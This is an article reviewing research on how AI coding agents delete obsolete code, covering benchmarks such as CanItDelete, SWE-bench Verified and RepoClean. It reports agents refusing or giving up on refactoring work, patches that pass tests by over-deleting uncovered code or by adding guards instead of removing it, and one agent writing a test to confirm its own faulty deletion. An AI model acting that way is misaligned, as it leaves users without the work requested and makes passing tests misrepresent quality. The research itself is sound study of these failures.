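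From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, incomplete deletions fell from 114 to 20, while edits that removed the whole target but were invalid rose from 14 to 32. Invalid edits rose mainly because GPT-5.6 Sol removed the whole target in 180 tasks, compared with 86 for GPT-4.1. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead treat the change as an exchange of one failure for another. The share of full removals that were invalid barely changed, from 16% to 18%, so GPT-5.6 Sol became much better at removing the whole target but no better at leaving the rest alone. That share is about 9% for Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can be good at both.

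### What the CanItDelete score leaves out

The 200 tasks are a deliberate stress test and represent fewer than 3 in every 1,000 of the edits the researchers ranked. A model that scores 79% on them would probably do better on something like the shop's one-line rounding rule. Ebrahimi and colleagues never posed the same 200 edits as open requests, so there is no matching unprompted score to compare with the 79%.

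Each task also covers only one file, though the rest of the commit may have changed other files, including by adding code. A developer who removes a function would normally look for other files that use it, and CanItDelete does not measure whether a model can do that. *RepoClean* (2026) sets cleanup tasks across whole repositories. About a quarter of the CanItDelete edits (53 of 200) are in test files, where deleting code may differ from removing a feature.

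GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the requests and was also one of the models tested. It may follow its own phrasing more easily than other models do, although it still scored below Claude Opus 4.8. Scores on a sample of human-written requests would show whether this affected the results, but Ebrahimi and colleagues do not report any.

The edits come from some of the best-known projects on GitHub, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge this risk but do not estimate its size. Memorisation would raise scores, while the choice of hard tasks lowers them, so 79% cannot be treated reliably as either an upper or a lower bound on capability.

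### Finding dead code

Dead code is in some ways the simplest target, because removing it should not change what the program does. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DCE-LLM*, built a system that has to decide whether a program contains dead code, point to it, explain it and produce a cleaned version. They distinguish unreachable code, which can never run, from unused code, which may run but whose result nothing uses. (Unused code in this sense is a little broader than dead code as code that never runs.)

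The researchers started with programming contest submissions. Existing tools labelled the unused code. For unreachable code, the researchers inserted blocks behind conditions that can never be true, such as a test for whether a number is smaller than itself rounded down. They wrote 62 such patterns, using 32 for training and 30 for testing. IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used code editor with built-in checks, detected only 18 of the 62.

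A small model first judges whether the program contains dead code. The system then removes one line at a time and marks a line as suspect if removing it makes the small model less confident that the program contains dead code. A second model, with 7 billion parameters, receives the suspect lines and writes the explanation and the cleaned program.

Chen and colleagues score detection with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged programs that contain that type of dead code) and recall (the share of programs containing it that the system flags).

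```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Chen and colleagues' system reached an F1 of 94% for unused code and 97% for unreachable code, compared with 41% and 64% for GPT-4o. But only their system had been trained on this task. When they replaced its 7-billion-parameter model with the same model before that training, F1 fell to 65% and 67%.

These figures measure how well a model finds dead code, which is only part of deleting it. Three programmers also checked 40 of the cleaned programs to see whether all the dead code was gone and the program still did the same thing. The system beat GPT-4o on this check too, but 40 examples is a small sample. The planted conditions are also artificial. In real projects, code more often becomes unnecessary because the plan for the product changed, which can't be discovered by analyzing the program's logic.

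### Choosing which logging to remove

Logging statements record what a program is doing so that developers can diagnose problems later. Too many slow the program down and bury useful information. In one case, users of vLLM, software for running language models, could turn off request logging, but two statements logged requests regardless of the setting. A developer deleted those two and left the other logging alone.

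Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, turned 387 real removals from Python and Java projects into tasks. For each task, they gave the agent the source file and the aim of the change, and explicitly asked it to remove at least one piece of logging code. They did not specify which pieces, how many or where, so the agent had to infer what the developer had in mind.

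The researchers tested eight combinations of agent and model, none of which used the models at the top of the CanItDelete table. Depending on the combination, the agents tried to remove 51.8% to 65.8% of the logging code that developers had removed, counting attempts they later undid. Only 11.1% to 19.6% of the final edits removed exactly the same logging as the developer and left unrelated code unchanged.

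The agents were willing to delete. Seven of the eight combinations deleted too much logging more often than too little. Across all eight, in 50% to 65% of tasks agents deleted logging that the developer had kept, and in 39% to 54% they missed logging that the developer had deleted. Agents that avoided deletion would also have missed many statements, but they would not have deleted so many that the developer had kept.

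When Yuan and colleagues supplied more information about the developer's intention, in the form of the commit message and any discussion of the change, the share of edits that matched the developer's rose from 11.1% to 22.2% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and from 19.6% to 28.2% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of the edits that didn't match may still be good, since two competent developers could easily disagree about which log messages are worth keeping. Yuan and colleagues therefore treat the figure as a measure of agreement with the developer, not of correctness.

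Agreement also depended on the type of task. When agents were asked to remove the supporting code for logging, such as imports and settings, they removed exactly the right logging code in 62.8% of cases but altered unrelated code in about three quarters. When they had to replace logging with something else, such as raising an error, only 5.9% of edits matched.

### Letting tests decide

If a developer's patch is only one of several reasonable answers, a task can instead accept any deletion that keeps the tests passing. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Order Is the Guarantee* with a system called DelScout. A model ranks the statements in a program by how safe they look to delete. DelScout tries the deletions in that order, runs the tests after each, and keeps the first one that passes. It stops after five attempts.

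The baseline uses no model and tries deleting the five shortest statements first. DelScout's main version tries the three shortest and then two that the model picked. On about 500 short Python programs, the baseline found an acceptable deletion in an average of 70.4 programs and the main version in 77.1. The main version did better in all nine runs. It also found more removable "if" statements, and it is hard to tell whether those are needed without understanding the code around them.

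Li and colleagues then used a stricter set of tests, which 170 of the programs passed before any deletion. The advantage disappeared, and both methods found 11 acceptable deletions. The baseline made 3 deletions that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and the mixtures made 7. At least some of the apparent improvement came from deleting code that the original tests did not cover.

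The same could happen in the shop. If no test includes an order for -2 cheeses, a model can delete the check that rejects negative quantities and still pass. A score based only on tests can reward over-deletion wherever the tests cover too little, which is one reason to also compare the edited code with a known correct version.

### Removing whole features

Research on "debloating", stripping a program down to the features somebody needs, offers a way to score both kinds of error. In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) tested eight tools, none based on language models. They first debloated 11 programs by hand to serve as the correct answers. For mkdir, a command that creates folders, they kept only the code for creating a folder with chosen permissions, which cut 5,673 lines to 2,967. Two researchers worked on each program independently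 and agreed closely about what should stay.

```
false removal   = needed code that the tool deleted / all needed code
false retention = unneeded code that the tool kept / all unneeded code
```

Tools that run the program on test cases and cut whatever those tests do not use deleted as much as 94% of the needed code. The deleted code included error handling, which tests rarely trigger, and code that stops parallel tasks from interfering with each other. Tools that analyse the program without running it deleted too little, and in some cases kept every function they should have deleted. A deletion score that did not count false removals would have ranked these tools in nearly the wrong order. *Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating* (2025) applies language models to the same job, partly in response to tools that delete too much.

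The best evidence on language models removing features comes from companies with too many feature flags. A feature flag is a switch in the code that lets a company turn a feature on for some users and not others. Once a new checkout page is on for everyone, for example, the switch and the old page are obsolete. Obsolete flags can also be dangerous. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) cites a trading firm that reused a stale flag and made $460 million of unintended trades in 45 minutes.

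Chandratre and Datar work at DoorDash, a delivery company with over 56,000 flags, of which 1,659 were stale in May 2026. Removing a flag can mean changing 3 to 20 files, because its name, the function that reads it and the code that depends on it are in different places. The model also needs the flag's current setting. If it treats an abandoned feature as one that went live, it will delete the working code and keep the failed experiment. DoorDash's system therefore looks up the live setting, and an engineer confirms it before an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 edits anything. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes a similar system in which Google's Gemini model receives the flag's name, its value and the files that use it.

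For 50 stale flags, DoorDash engineers accepted 31 of the agent's changes as they were and another 14 after revision. The other five needed substantial work by an engineer. In all five, the agent had removed most of the obsolete code but missed one or two links in a long chain of functions. Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs in any of the 50 changes. Six of the 14 revisions concerned missing tests, but they give two accounts of the other eight. In one passage they attribute all eight to leftover dead code, while in a later breakdown they attribute six to faulty changes to tests and only two to leftover variables.

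The DoorDash agent mostly erred by deleting too little, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol on CanItDelete mostly erred by deleting too much. The set-up may explain some of the difference, because the DoorDash agent had to get the tests to pass before it could submit a change, and tests are better at catching when needed code is deleted than when useless code is left behind. The 50 flags all come from one company and the agent tried each only once, so the 90% acceptance rate may not hold elsewhere. Still, it suggests that an agent with a named target, the relevant facts and working tests can usually complete a deletion that spans many files.

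### Merging duplicates

Removing duplication is harder to score, because the model has to write a shared version before it can delete the copies. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave agents collections of related programs and told them to move the common parts into a library that every program would use. The programs had to keep passing their tests, and the result was supposed to be simpler than the original.

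Counting lines is a poor measure of simplicity, since a programmer can cram a lot into one unreadable line. Kovačič and colleagues instead used a language model to estimate how predictable the code is. They added the description length of the library to that of each program given the library:

```
description length = −log p(library) − Σ log p(program | library)
```

Repeated code adds little to this measure if the model can predict it from the library, but a short call to a shared function normally adds less. A ratio below 1 means the new code is simpler than the old.

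On solutions to contest problems, OpenAI's Codex agent achieved a complexity ratio of 0.83, but only 74% of the tests passed. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 82.5% of tests passing but made the code slightly more complex, with a ratio of 1.07. The researchers' own method generated eight rewrites of each small group of programs and kept the simplest one that passed at least as many tests as the original. Using o4-mini, the same model as Codex, it reached a ratio of 0.53 with about 91% of tests passing. The model could evidently produce good merged versions some of the time, and the method did better partly because it selected them.

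On larger collections of code, every result that Kovačič and colleagues list was 1.2 to 9.1 times as complex as the original. Claude Code sometimes wrote a library, imported it in the right place, and then wrote the same logic again instead of using it. Some agents gave up early or refused to edit the code. Kovačič and colleagues suspect that training had rewarded these agents only for correctness, and the original code already passed its tests. These models date from early 2025, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 had already reduced the complexity ratio on contest problems to 0.77.

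*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) uses a more direct check in a small benchmark called ArkBench. One task asks the agent to move a duplicated subtotal calculation into a shared function. Hidden tests check that the shop program still works, and a separate script catches an agent that does nothing by inspecting the structure of the code.

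## Measuring unprompted deletion in ordinary bug fixes

To measure how much code a model deletes unprompted, an evaluator needs requests that do not ask for deletion and a record of what a developer deleted in response to the same requests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks, provides both. Each task starts from a real project just before a developer fixed a bug. The model reads the bug report and changes the code without seeing the tests that decide whether it passes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one setup, in which the prompt tells the model not to modify the tests and the evaluators remove the project's later history so the model cannot look up the developer's fix.

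Ebrahimi and colleagues analysed patches that other teams had submitted to the benchmark's public leaderboard. From each of five model families, they took the latest submission that used the OpenHands harness: GLM-4.6, GPT-5, Kimi K2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Salesforce SAGE. The submissions date from July to November 2025.

### Counting the developer's deletions

The analysis covers the 377 of 500 tasks in which the developer removed at least one line from a Python file other than a test file. Lines that the developer only moved do not count, so the researchers ignore any removed line that reappears among the developer's additions in the same function, class or module (a single Python file). The model gets credit only for deleting a line in the same place as the developer, not for removing identical text elsewhere.

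For each task, deletion recall is the share of the developer's deletions that the model also made:

```
R = |G ∩ M| / |G|

G = the lines the developer deleted
M = the lines the model deleted
```

Ebrahimi and colleagues average deletion recall over tasks, so a task with one line to delete counts as much as a task with twenty. Suppose a model deletes the only line it should in one task and 5 of the 20 it should in another. Its recall is 100% and 25%, for an average of 62.5%, although it deleted only 6 of the 21 lines (29%).

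They also report deletion precision, the share of the model's deletions that the developer also made. A model that deleted whole files would have high recall and low precision.

This definition of a deletion also covers the old version of any line that the developer altered. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints a fix from Django, a web framework, which had accepted usernames ending in a line break. The developer changed the end of a search pattern in two places. That counts as two deletions, although the program had no obsolete code. A model that makes the same changes gets full recall without showing any tendency to remove code.

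The measure can also count code as deleted when the model kept it. In Python, putting a line under a new condition means indenting it, and a patch then lists the old line as removed and the indented one as added. The researchers describe discarding moved lines from the developer's patch, but they mention no such step for the model's. If they did not take this step, some code that models wrapped in conditions counts as deleted, and the true recall is lower than the published figures.

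To compare the models on the same tasks, the analysis includes only tasks that all five models solved or all five failed. Of the 377 tasks, all five solved 197 and all five failed 57. The other 123 had mixed results and were excluded.

### How much the models deleted

| Model | Recall, solved tasks | Precision, solved tasks | Recall, failed tasks | Precision, failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.7% | 74.3% | 30.4% | 47.0% |
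| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 69.3% | 29.9% | 35.6% |
| Salesforce SAGE | 68.0% | 66.2% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 67.5% | 70.7% | 24.0% | 34.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 65.2% | 70.6% | 19.8% | 35.0% |

Even when every model passed the tests, the patches missed an average of 28% to 35% of the developer's deletions per task. The median recall on solved tasks was 100% for all five models, so each model deleted every line that the developer had in at least half of these tasks. Given the overall averages, recall on the remaining tasks can have averaged no more than 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 30% for Kimi K2.

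For the solved tasks, the precision figures cast doubt on Ebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that every model deletes less than the developer. In any one task, recall divided by precision equals the number of lines the model deleted divided by the number the developer deleted. Averages over many tasks need not follow this rule exactly, but with recall of 68.5% and precision of 69.3%, GPT-5 probably deleted about as many lines as the developers did, though some were different lines. The table shows that models miss many of the developer's deletions, but not that they delete too little overall.

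On the 57 failed tasks, recall fell to between 19.8% and 30.4%. Leaving code in place did not necessarily make these patches fail. A patch based on a wrong diagnosis will often change the wrong part of the program and miss the developer's deletions along with the rest of the fix. Faulty tests may also have rejected some good patches. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In more than a third of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many working solutions.

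A model cannot delete code it never finds, so for the 197 solved tasks the researchers also checked how close each patch came to the code the developer deleted.

| How close the model's patch came | Share of the developer's deletions, across the five models |
|---|---|
| Changed the right file | 92.5% to 94.4% |
| Changed something in the right function, class or module | 68.1% to 74.4% |
| Deleted the exact line | 44.6% to 51.6% |

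The last row is lower than the recall figures for the same tasks because it pools all deleted lines, which gives long deletions more weight. Models evidently do worse when the developer removed a lot of code.

Finding the right file is rarely the problem. For roughly a fifth to a quarter of the deletions, the model edited the right file but not the right function. For another 21% to 28%, it edited the right function but left the line unchanged. This last group is the best evidence that search is not the only problem, but the model may have overlooked some of those lines too. A function can be long, and for code outside any function or class, an edit anywhere in the file counts as being in the right place. These figures therefore do not show whether the model failed to notice obsolete code or chose to keep it.

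### Guard-and-Go

To find out how models fix bugs without making the developer's deletions, Ebrahimi and colleagues had a language model, MiniMax-M2.7, compare each submitted patch with the developer's and assign it one of three labels. MiniMax-M2.7 had to quote lines from the patches as evidence, and the researchers rejected any label whose quotations they could not find there. They obtained 2,358 labelled patches from nearly all 500 tasks, and 1,703 of those patches passed.

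| Label | What the patch does | Share of all patches | Share that pass | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-and-Replace | Removes or replaces most of what the developer removed | 50.8% | 85.2% | 59.9% |
| Guard-and-Go | Keeps it and adds a condition or bypass around it | 29.0% | 72.2% | 29.0% |
| Non-reference alternative | Fixes the problem elsewhere | 20.2% | 39.6% | 11.1% |

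A real bug shows how a Guard-and-Go patch can pass. Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, lets users put arrays of data into tables. If each entry had several named fields, such as a star's name and brightness, the library automatically converted the array to a special type. Users wanted this to stop, so the developer deleted the seven lines responsible. The code below is a simplified version of those lines, followed by an invented Guard-and-Go patch.

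```
# Before
if has_named_fields(data):
    data = data.view(NdarrayMixin)

# The developer's fix removes both lines

# An invented Guard-and-Go fix
if type(data) is np.ndarray:
    pass    # leave ordinary arrays alone
elif has_named_fields(data):
    data = data.view(NdarrayMixin)
```

A test that puts an ordinary NumPy array into a table passes with either fix. But NumPy also has variants of its basic array type, and the invented fix still converts those. Someone who puts one into a table will see the old behaviour and may well report it as a new bug.

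The example also shows that an "open" request can be almost explicit. When a user asks for the library to stop converting arrays, the programmer can nearly tell from the request which code to remove. The programmer can't do this when a user reports only that a total is wrong. The recall figures average over both kinds of request.

The invented patch belongs to the most common form of Guard-and-Go, which the researchers call "Retained Path as Live Fallback". The new condition catches the reported case, and everything else still goes through the code that the developer deleted. This form accounts for 221 of the 550 patches that they could classify by form (40.2%). Another 95 patches make an exception for one kind of input and leave the general rule unchanged. Another 60 check whether something the old code needs is missing and, if so, return a default value instead of running that code. Only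 10 route execution so that the old code can never run. The leftover code is therefore rarely dead, and maintainers have to work out when it still applies.

Language models largely defined these forms. Two models described 30 patches in batches of five, and a third merged their descriptions into categories, stopping when two batches in a row produced no new categories. The third model then proposed grouping the 23 categories into ten forms, which the researchers reviewed and finalised. MiniMax-M2.7 sorted the 684 Guard-and-Go patches into these forms and left 134 unclassified.

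One of the researchers then checked five patches from each form and found that the quoted lines fitted the definition in all 50. This check is reassuring about the patches that MiniMax-M2.7 managed to sort, but it does not show how many of the other 134 it mislabeled as Guard-and-Go, or how often it missed the pattern in patches with a different label.

The labels also cover tasks in which the developer deleted very little. Only 377 tasks contain a deletion under the recall rules, so the five models produced at most 1,885 patches for them. At least 473 of the 2,358 labelled patches, a fifth of the total, come from the remaining tasks, where it is hard to see what deleted code a model could have kept. Some forms of Guard-and-Go also sound more like ordinary additions, such as when the patch "introduces new logic or parameters" where the developer restructured the code. The 29.0% is best treated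 as a rough estimate until somebody has checked a random sample of all the labels by hand.

Passing Guard-and-Go patches were larger than the developer's in 61.1% of cases, ranging from 97.8% for GLM-4.6 to 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, whose patches were more often smaller than the developer's. Size here means lines added plus lines deleted, so it is a poor measure of whether the program grew. For example, a two-line guard is a smaller patch than the seven-line deletion in Astropy, but it leaves the program nine lines longer than the developer's version.

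### Tests that fail while the old code remains

Guard-and-Go patches can pass because tests mostly check what a program does. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to see how many passing patches would still pass if removing the old code were required, so they added a deletion-sensitive check to some of the tasks. This check fails if the old code is still present.

The analysis covered 65 of 69 tasks in which deletions make up at least a quarter of the lines the developer changed. It excluded comments and blank lines, grouped the other deleted lines into units such as a complete "if" block, and scored each unit by how much it was likely to matter. For example, removing a statement that controls which code runs next earned three points, and removing an assignment earned one. The highest-scoring unit in each task became the target.

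This gave 63 tasks with a target. The researchers excluded 24 because existing tests already covered the target, and five more because no stable check could distinguish the original code from the developer's version. In each of the remaining 34, the new check searches the source file for the target lines without running the program. It fails on the original code and passes on the developer's version.

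The leaderboard submissions were all from 2025, so the researchers ran four newer models on these tasks, once each.

| Model | Passed the original tests | Also removed the target | Passed but kept the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 26 of 34 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 of 34 | 15 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 of 34 | 14 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 of 34 | 10 | 8 |
| All four | 86 of 136 (63.2%) | 57 (41.9%) | 29 |

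About a third of the passing patches (29 of 86) kept the target. If the 86 were independent, a 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 25% to 44%. The real uncertainty is greater because the four models worked on the same 34 tasks. The models' counts in the last column differ by at most two tasks, which is too small a difference to rank them.

The newer models evidently still leave a good deal of code that developers removed, but the fall from 63.2% to 41.9% is weak evidence about bug fixes in general. The researchers chose tasks with many deletions, then kept only those where the existing tests did not cover the target, which is where leftover code was most likely to escape notice. In the 24 tasks they excluded, a model that kept the target would have been more likely to fail the original tests, so an extra check would presumably have changed fewer results.

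A patch that keeps the target also fails the check even if it handles every input correctly, although nobody told the models to delete the target. Because the check compares text, a patch that rewrites the old logic in different words might pass. The check measures whether the lines the developer removed are gone, which often, but not always, means the obsolete code is gone.

These 34 tasks would make a good matched comparison of the kind described earlier. The targets are known, the scoring is automatic, and the researchers have already run the tasks without an instruction to delete. The comparison still needs a second run in which the prompt adds an instruction to remove the target. If the models then removed nearly all of the targets they had kept, inability would be a poor explanation for the 29 leftovers. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not do this second run, and their CanItDelete tasks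 use different code.

### When a mismatch is not a mistake

Ebrahimi and colleagues use the developer's patch as a reference but accept that other fixes may be just as good. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compared the working patches that four models wrote for the same bugs with one another and with the developer's. On tasks from SWE-bench, 81.7% of cases had at least two different working solutions. Across all the tasks in the study, 11.2% had five, meaning that the four models and the developer each fixed the bug differently. Maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests, as METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes. Even so, a model that misses some of the developer's deletions has not necessarily done worse.

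Developers also change things that a bug fix does not require. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) examined bug-fixing commits line by line and estimated that 60% to 93% of the changed lines in production code contributed to the fix. The rest might be tidying or unrelated work. A model that fixes only the bug will miss any deletions among these other lines, which lowers its recall.

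When a developer deletes code that the bug fix did not require and the model leaves it in, the model's recall falls. That penalty is unfair if recall is meant to measure correctness, but it reflects a real difference in unprompted deletion, because the developer cleaned up without being asked and the model did not.

The most useful missing measurement is how much two developers' deletions would overlap. Nobody has had several people fix these bugs separately and calculated one person's deletion recall against another's patch. If two competent developers typically shared 70% of their deletions, the models' 65% to 72% would be ordinary human variation, but if they shared 95%, the models would be far behind. The recall figures are compatible with both, although the frequency of Guard-and-Go suggests that at least part of the difference between the models' deletions and the developers' is systematic.

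Counting only solved tasks also makes models look more reluctant to delete than to add. A patch that lacks code the fix requires will usually fail the tests and be excluded, but a patch that lacks a deletion often passes. A model that skips all kinds of optional work could therefore seem to skip deletions in particular. A control with optional additions would help, but the researchers did not run one.

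The roughly seven-point difference between the best deletion recall, 71.7%, and the best CanItDelete score, 79.0%, does not measure the gap between unprompted and explicit deletion. The two figures come from different models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8) working on different code. CanItDelete tasks are unusually hard deletions within a single file, while the recall figure covers only bugs that all five models fixed. Recall also gives partial credit, so a model that deletes three of the four lines the developer deleted scores 75%, whereas it would score zero for that task on CanItDelete.

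Memorization may have raised the recall figures. SWE-bench Verified uses public code, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. In these tests, GPT-5 questioned other models for up to 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 recited the code the developer had deleted from Astropy, along with the comment above it. That model also has the highest deletion recall of the five. The two results may be unrelated, but a model that has memorized a fix could easily delete lines it would otherwise have left alone.

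Because of this contamination and the faulty tests, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, saying that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect real improvements in programming ability. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but the models' patches still show how they edit code.

### Evidence from everyday projects

A benchmark covers a few hundred bugs in 12 Python projects, so the same pattern may not appear when people use coding agents for their own work.

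*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,998 commits that coding agents made to 1,613 Java projects. A program detected 51,412 refactorings, 36.6% of them in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring. This suggests agents often tidy code while doing something else, which fits poorly with the idea that they avoid all optional work. If anything, the figure is too low, because the researchers counted a message as mentioning refactoring if it contained any of a long list of terms, including common words such as "add" and "fix".

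However, agents rarely seem to refactor to remove duplication. Among commits that mentioned refactoring, GPT-4.1-mini judged this to be the main purpose of only 1.1%, compared with 13.7% in an earlier study of human programmers at Microsoft. The most common change was renaming a variable. The number of "code smells" (signs of poor design, such as overlong functions) typically did not change.

The comparison with humans needs caution because the two figures come from different studies, with different programmers and ways of collecting data. OpenAI's Codex made 89.3% of the agents' commits, so the results may reflect Codex more than coding agents generally. The researchers also worked from commit messages and the titles of pull requests (proposed changes that await review), which do not show what the developer told the agent to do. If a commit renames variables, the agent may have chosen to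 do so or the developer may have asked for it.

Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *What to Cut?*, studied unnecessary code that agents added. They followed 12,343 functions in agents' merged pull requests to Python projects. Only 2.6% of the functions disappeared before merging. But three quarters of the pull requests went through without revisions, and in those that people revised, 9.9% of the functions disappeared. The functions that reviewers removed tended to be longer and have longer names.

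The researchers also gave GPT-4o the functions and asked it to predict which would be removed. It identified 2.6% of the removed functions. In one case, it predicted that a function would be kept because the code was readable and followed good practice, but the project did not need it. GPT-4o seems to miss unnecessary code, and a model that cannot recognise such code will not remove it unprompted. But the test was hard because GPT-4o saw only the function itself, and even an experienced programmer would struggle to judge whether a project needs a function without seeing the project. A simple statistical model identified 82.5% of the removed functions from features such as length, but about 95% of the functions it flagged were kept.

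These removals also concern a different problem from the rest of this section. The agents had written too much code, whereas Guard-and-Go patches keep old code that should be deleted. Watanabe and colleagues point out that a reviewer may also remove a good function because the project's plans have changed.

The largest dataset comes from GitClear, a company that sells software for measuring programmers' output. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), GitClear and its partner GitKraken analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Changes that removed or updated code more than a year old fell by 74%. Duplicated code, defined as repeated blocks of five or more meaningful lines, rose by 81%, and code that hides errors rose by 47%.

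These findings are consistent with language models leaving old code in place, but LeadDev also reports that only a quarter of commits are AI-assisted. If those commits never touched old code and the others carried on as in 2023, changes to old code would fall by about 25%, assuming commits of similar size. The reported fall is 74%, so most of it must have another source, such as AI use that GitClear did not record or a growing share of young projects with little old code.

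GitClear's own earlier report shows how misleading such comparisons can be. In *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, Harding (2026), GitClear's chief executive, compared programmers who regularly used AI with those who did not, over 2,172 working weeks. The regular users produced 4.2 times as much as the others, but only about 25% more than they themselves had produced a year earlier. Senior programmers and people at start-ups use AI more, and they were already producing more.

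In the same data, regular AI users rewrote or deleted 9.4 times as much code soon after writing it. People could cite that figure to argue that AI leads to more deletion just as easily as others cite the 74% fall to argue the opposite. The two figures are compatible because the first covers new code and the second covers old code. But the data don't record which code was obsolete, so we can't tell whether programmers and their tools deleted too much or too little.

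Field data of this kind have no comparison condition in which the agent is explicitly asked to delete code. When an agent leaves two copies of a function, it may be unable to merge them safely, it may have failed to detect the second copy, or the developer may have told it to keep the change small. To find out which, researchers would have to give the same agent the same code and ask it to remove the duplicate.

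## The same repositories under two instructions

Ebrahimi and colleagues measured explicit deletion on one set of code and unprompted deletion on another. *RepoClean*, a benchmark from November 2026, comes closest to measuring both on the same code. It has 200 cleanup tasks from 34 popular Python projects. For 40 of those tasks, the researchers also gave three models a request that mentions only a repair. The code, tools and time limit stayed the same, so apart from chance, any difference in what the models deleted comes from the instructions.

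### Putting deleted code back

The researchers sample older versions of a project, up to 750 commits back. They compare each one with the current version and pick out places where developers deleted lines and added none. They put the deleted code back into the current version and run the project's tests. If a test file that passed before now fails, the broken program becomes a task. The correct patch deletes the restored code and adds nothing.

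This gives a cleaner reference than a developer's bug fix. In the SWE-bench Verified analysis, the old version of any altered line counts as a deletion, but here every reference line is code the project has already removed.

One of the projects is Jedi, a library that completes Python code as programmers type. According to Jedi's *Changelog*, the project dropped support for Python 2 in December 2020. Its developers could then delete a helper function that converted Python 2 text before the library saved data, and the two lines that called it. A shortened version looks like this:

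```
# Current version
def pickle_dump(data, file, protocol):
    pickle.dump(data, file, protocol)

# With the old code put back
def _python2_dct_keys_to_unicode(data):
    ...    # 11 more lines that convert Python 2 text

def pickle_dump(data, file, protocol):
    if not is_py3:
        data = _python2_dct_keys_to_unicode(data)
    pickle.dump(data, file, protocol)
```

The variable "is_py3" recorded whether the program was running on Python 3. The developers deleted its definition too, but the researchers restored only code from inside functions and classes, so the definition is still missing and Python stops with an error whenever "pickle_dump" runs. The definition is also absent from Debian's *_compatibility.py*, a copy of the cleaned-up file from a later release.

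Obsolete code in an ordinary project is rarely this easy to spot. If Jedi's developers had forgotten those two lines, they would probably have left the definition too, and the program would have kept working. The helper function is harder to notice because it causes no error by itself, so an agent that only follows error messages has no reason to look at it once the two lines are gone.

The tasks are also much larger than this excerpt. Each one puts back 100 to 600 lines across 10 to 200 functions, while the median CanItDelete task involves 34 lines in one file.

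To stop agents from looking up the answer, the researchers replace the project's history with a single commit, give every file the same date, and cut off internet access. They also hide every test file that passes on the current version and use those files for scoring. Most of the tests that agents can still see therefore fail or do not run, even on the correct code. An agent can write its own tests, but it has no reliable signal that the job is finished.

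### Three scores

```
resolved = tasks where every hidden test file passes / all tasks

recovery = failing test files that the edit makes pass
           / test files that failed before the edit

coverage = restored lines that the agent deleted / all restored lines
```

Coverage is another name for deletion recall, and it ignores blank lines. The Jedi excerpt has 14 restored lines, 12 in the helper function and two in "pickle_dump". If these 14 lines were the whole task, four possible edits would score as follows.

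| Edit | Does the error stop? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the helper and the two lines that call it | Yes | 100% |
| Delete only the two lines | Yes | 14% |
| Delete nothing and add "is_py3 = True" | Yes | 0% |
| Delete only the helper | No | 86% |

So an agent can repair the program while deleting almost nothing, or delete most of the old code and leave the program broken.

Coverage does not penalize over-deletion, although deleting needed code may make a hidden test fail. Like the recall measure for SWE-bench Verified, it may also count old lines as deleted when the agent only indented them under a new condition. The model is more likely to add such conditions when it is only repairing code, so this flaw would make the gap between the two instructions look smaller than it is.

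### Results under the cleanup instruction

The researchers ran seven models in the same harness, mini-swe-agent, and told them to find and remove the obsolete code. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, deleted 76.2% of the restored lines but resolved only 46 of the 200 tasks (23%). The other six resolved between 2 and 43 tasks.

An agent that misses a quarter of the old code can easily miss a line that breaks a test, and a single failing test file leaves the task unresolved. GPT-6 Astra's success rate also tended to fall as tasks involved more lines and files.

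In some failures, models kept obsolete code they had been told to remove. In one Jedi task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept an old method for saving an object's state and added a matching method for restoring that state. The correct patch only deletes the old method.

Other failures involved deleting too much. In explainshell, a tool that explains shell commands, Kimi K3 deleted an interface that the program still needed. It then wrote a test to confirm that the interface was gone, and the test passed. Hiding the tests may make such mistakes more likely, because a function that only tests or outside programs use will look unused.

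To count how often agents broke working code, the researchers looked at the 113 tasks in which at least one hidden test file still passed after they restored the old code. The seven models made a total of 791 runs on these tasks. In 115 runs (15%), the agent caused at least one passing test file to fail. In 72 of those 115, it also got at least one failing test file to pass.

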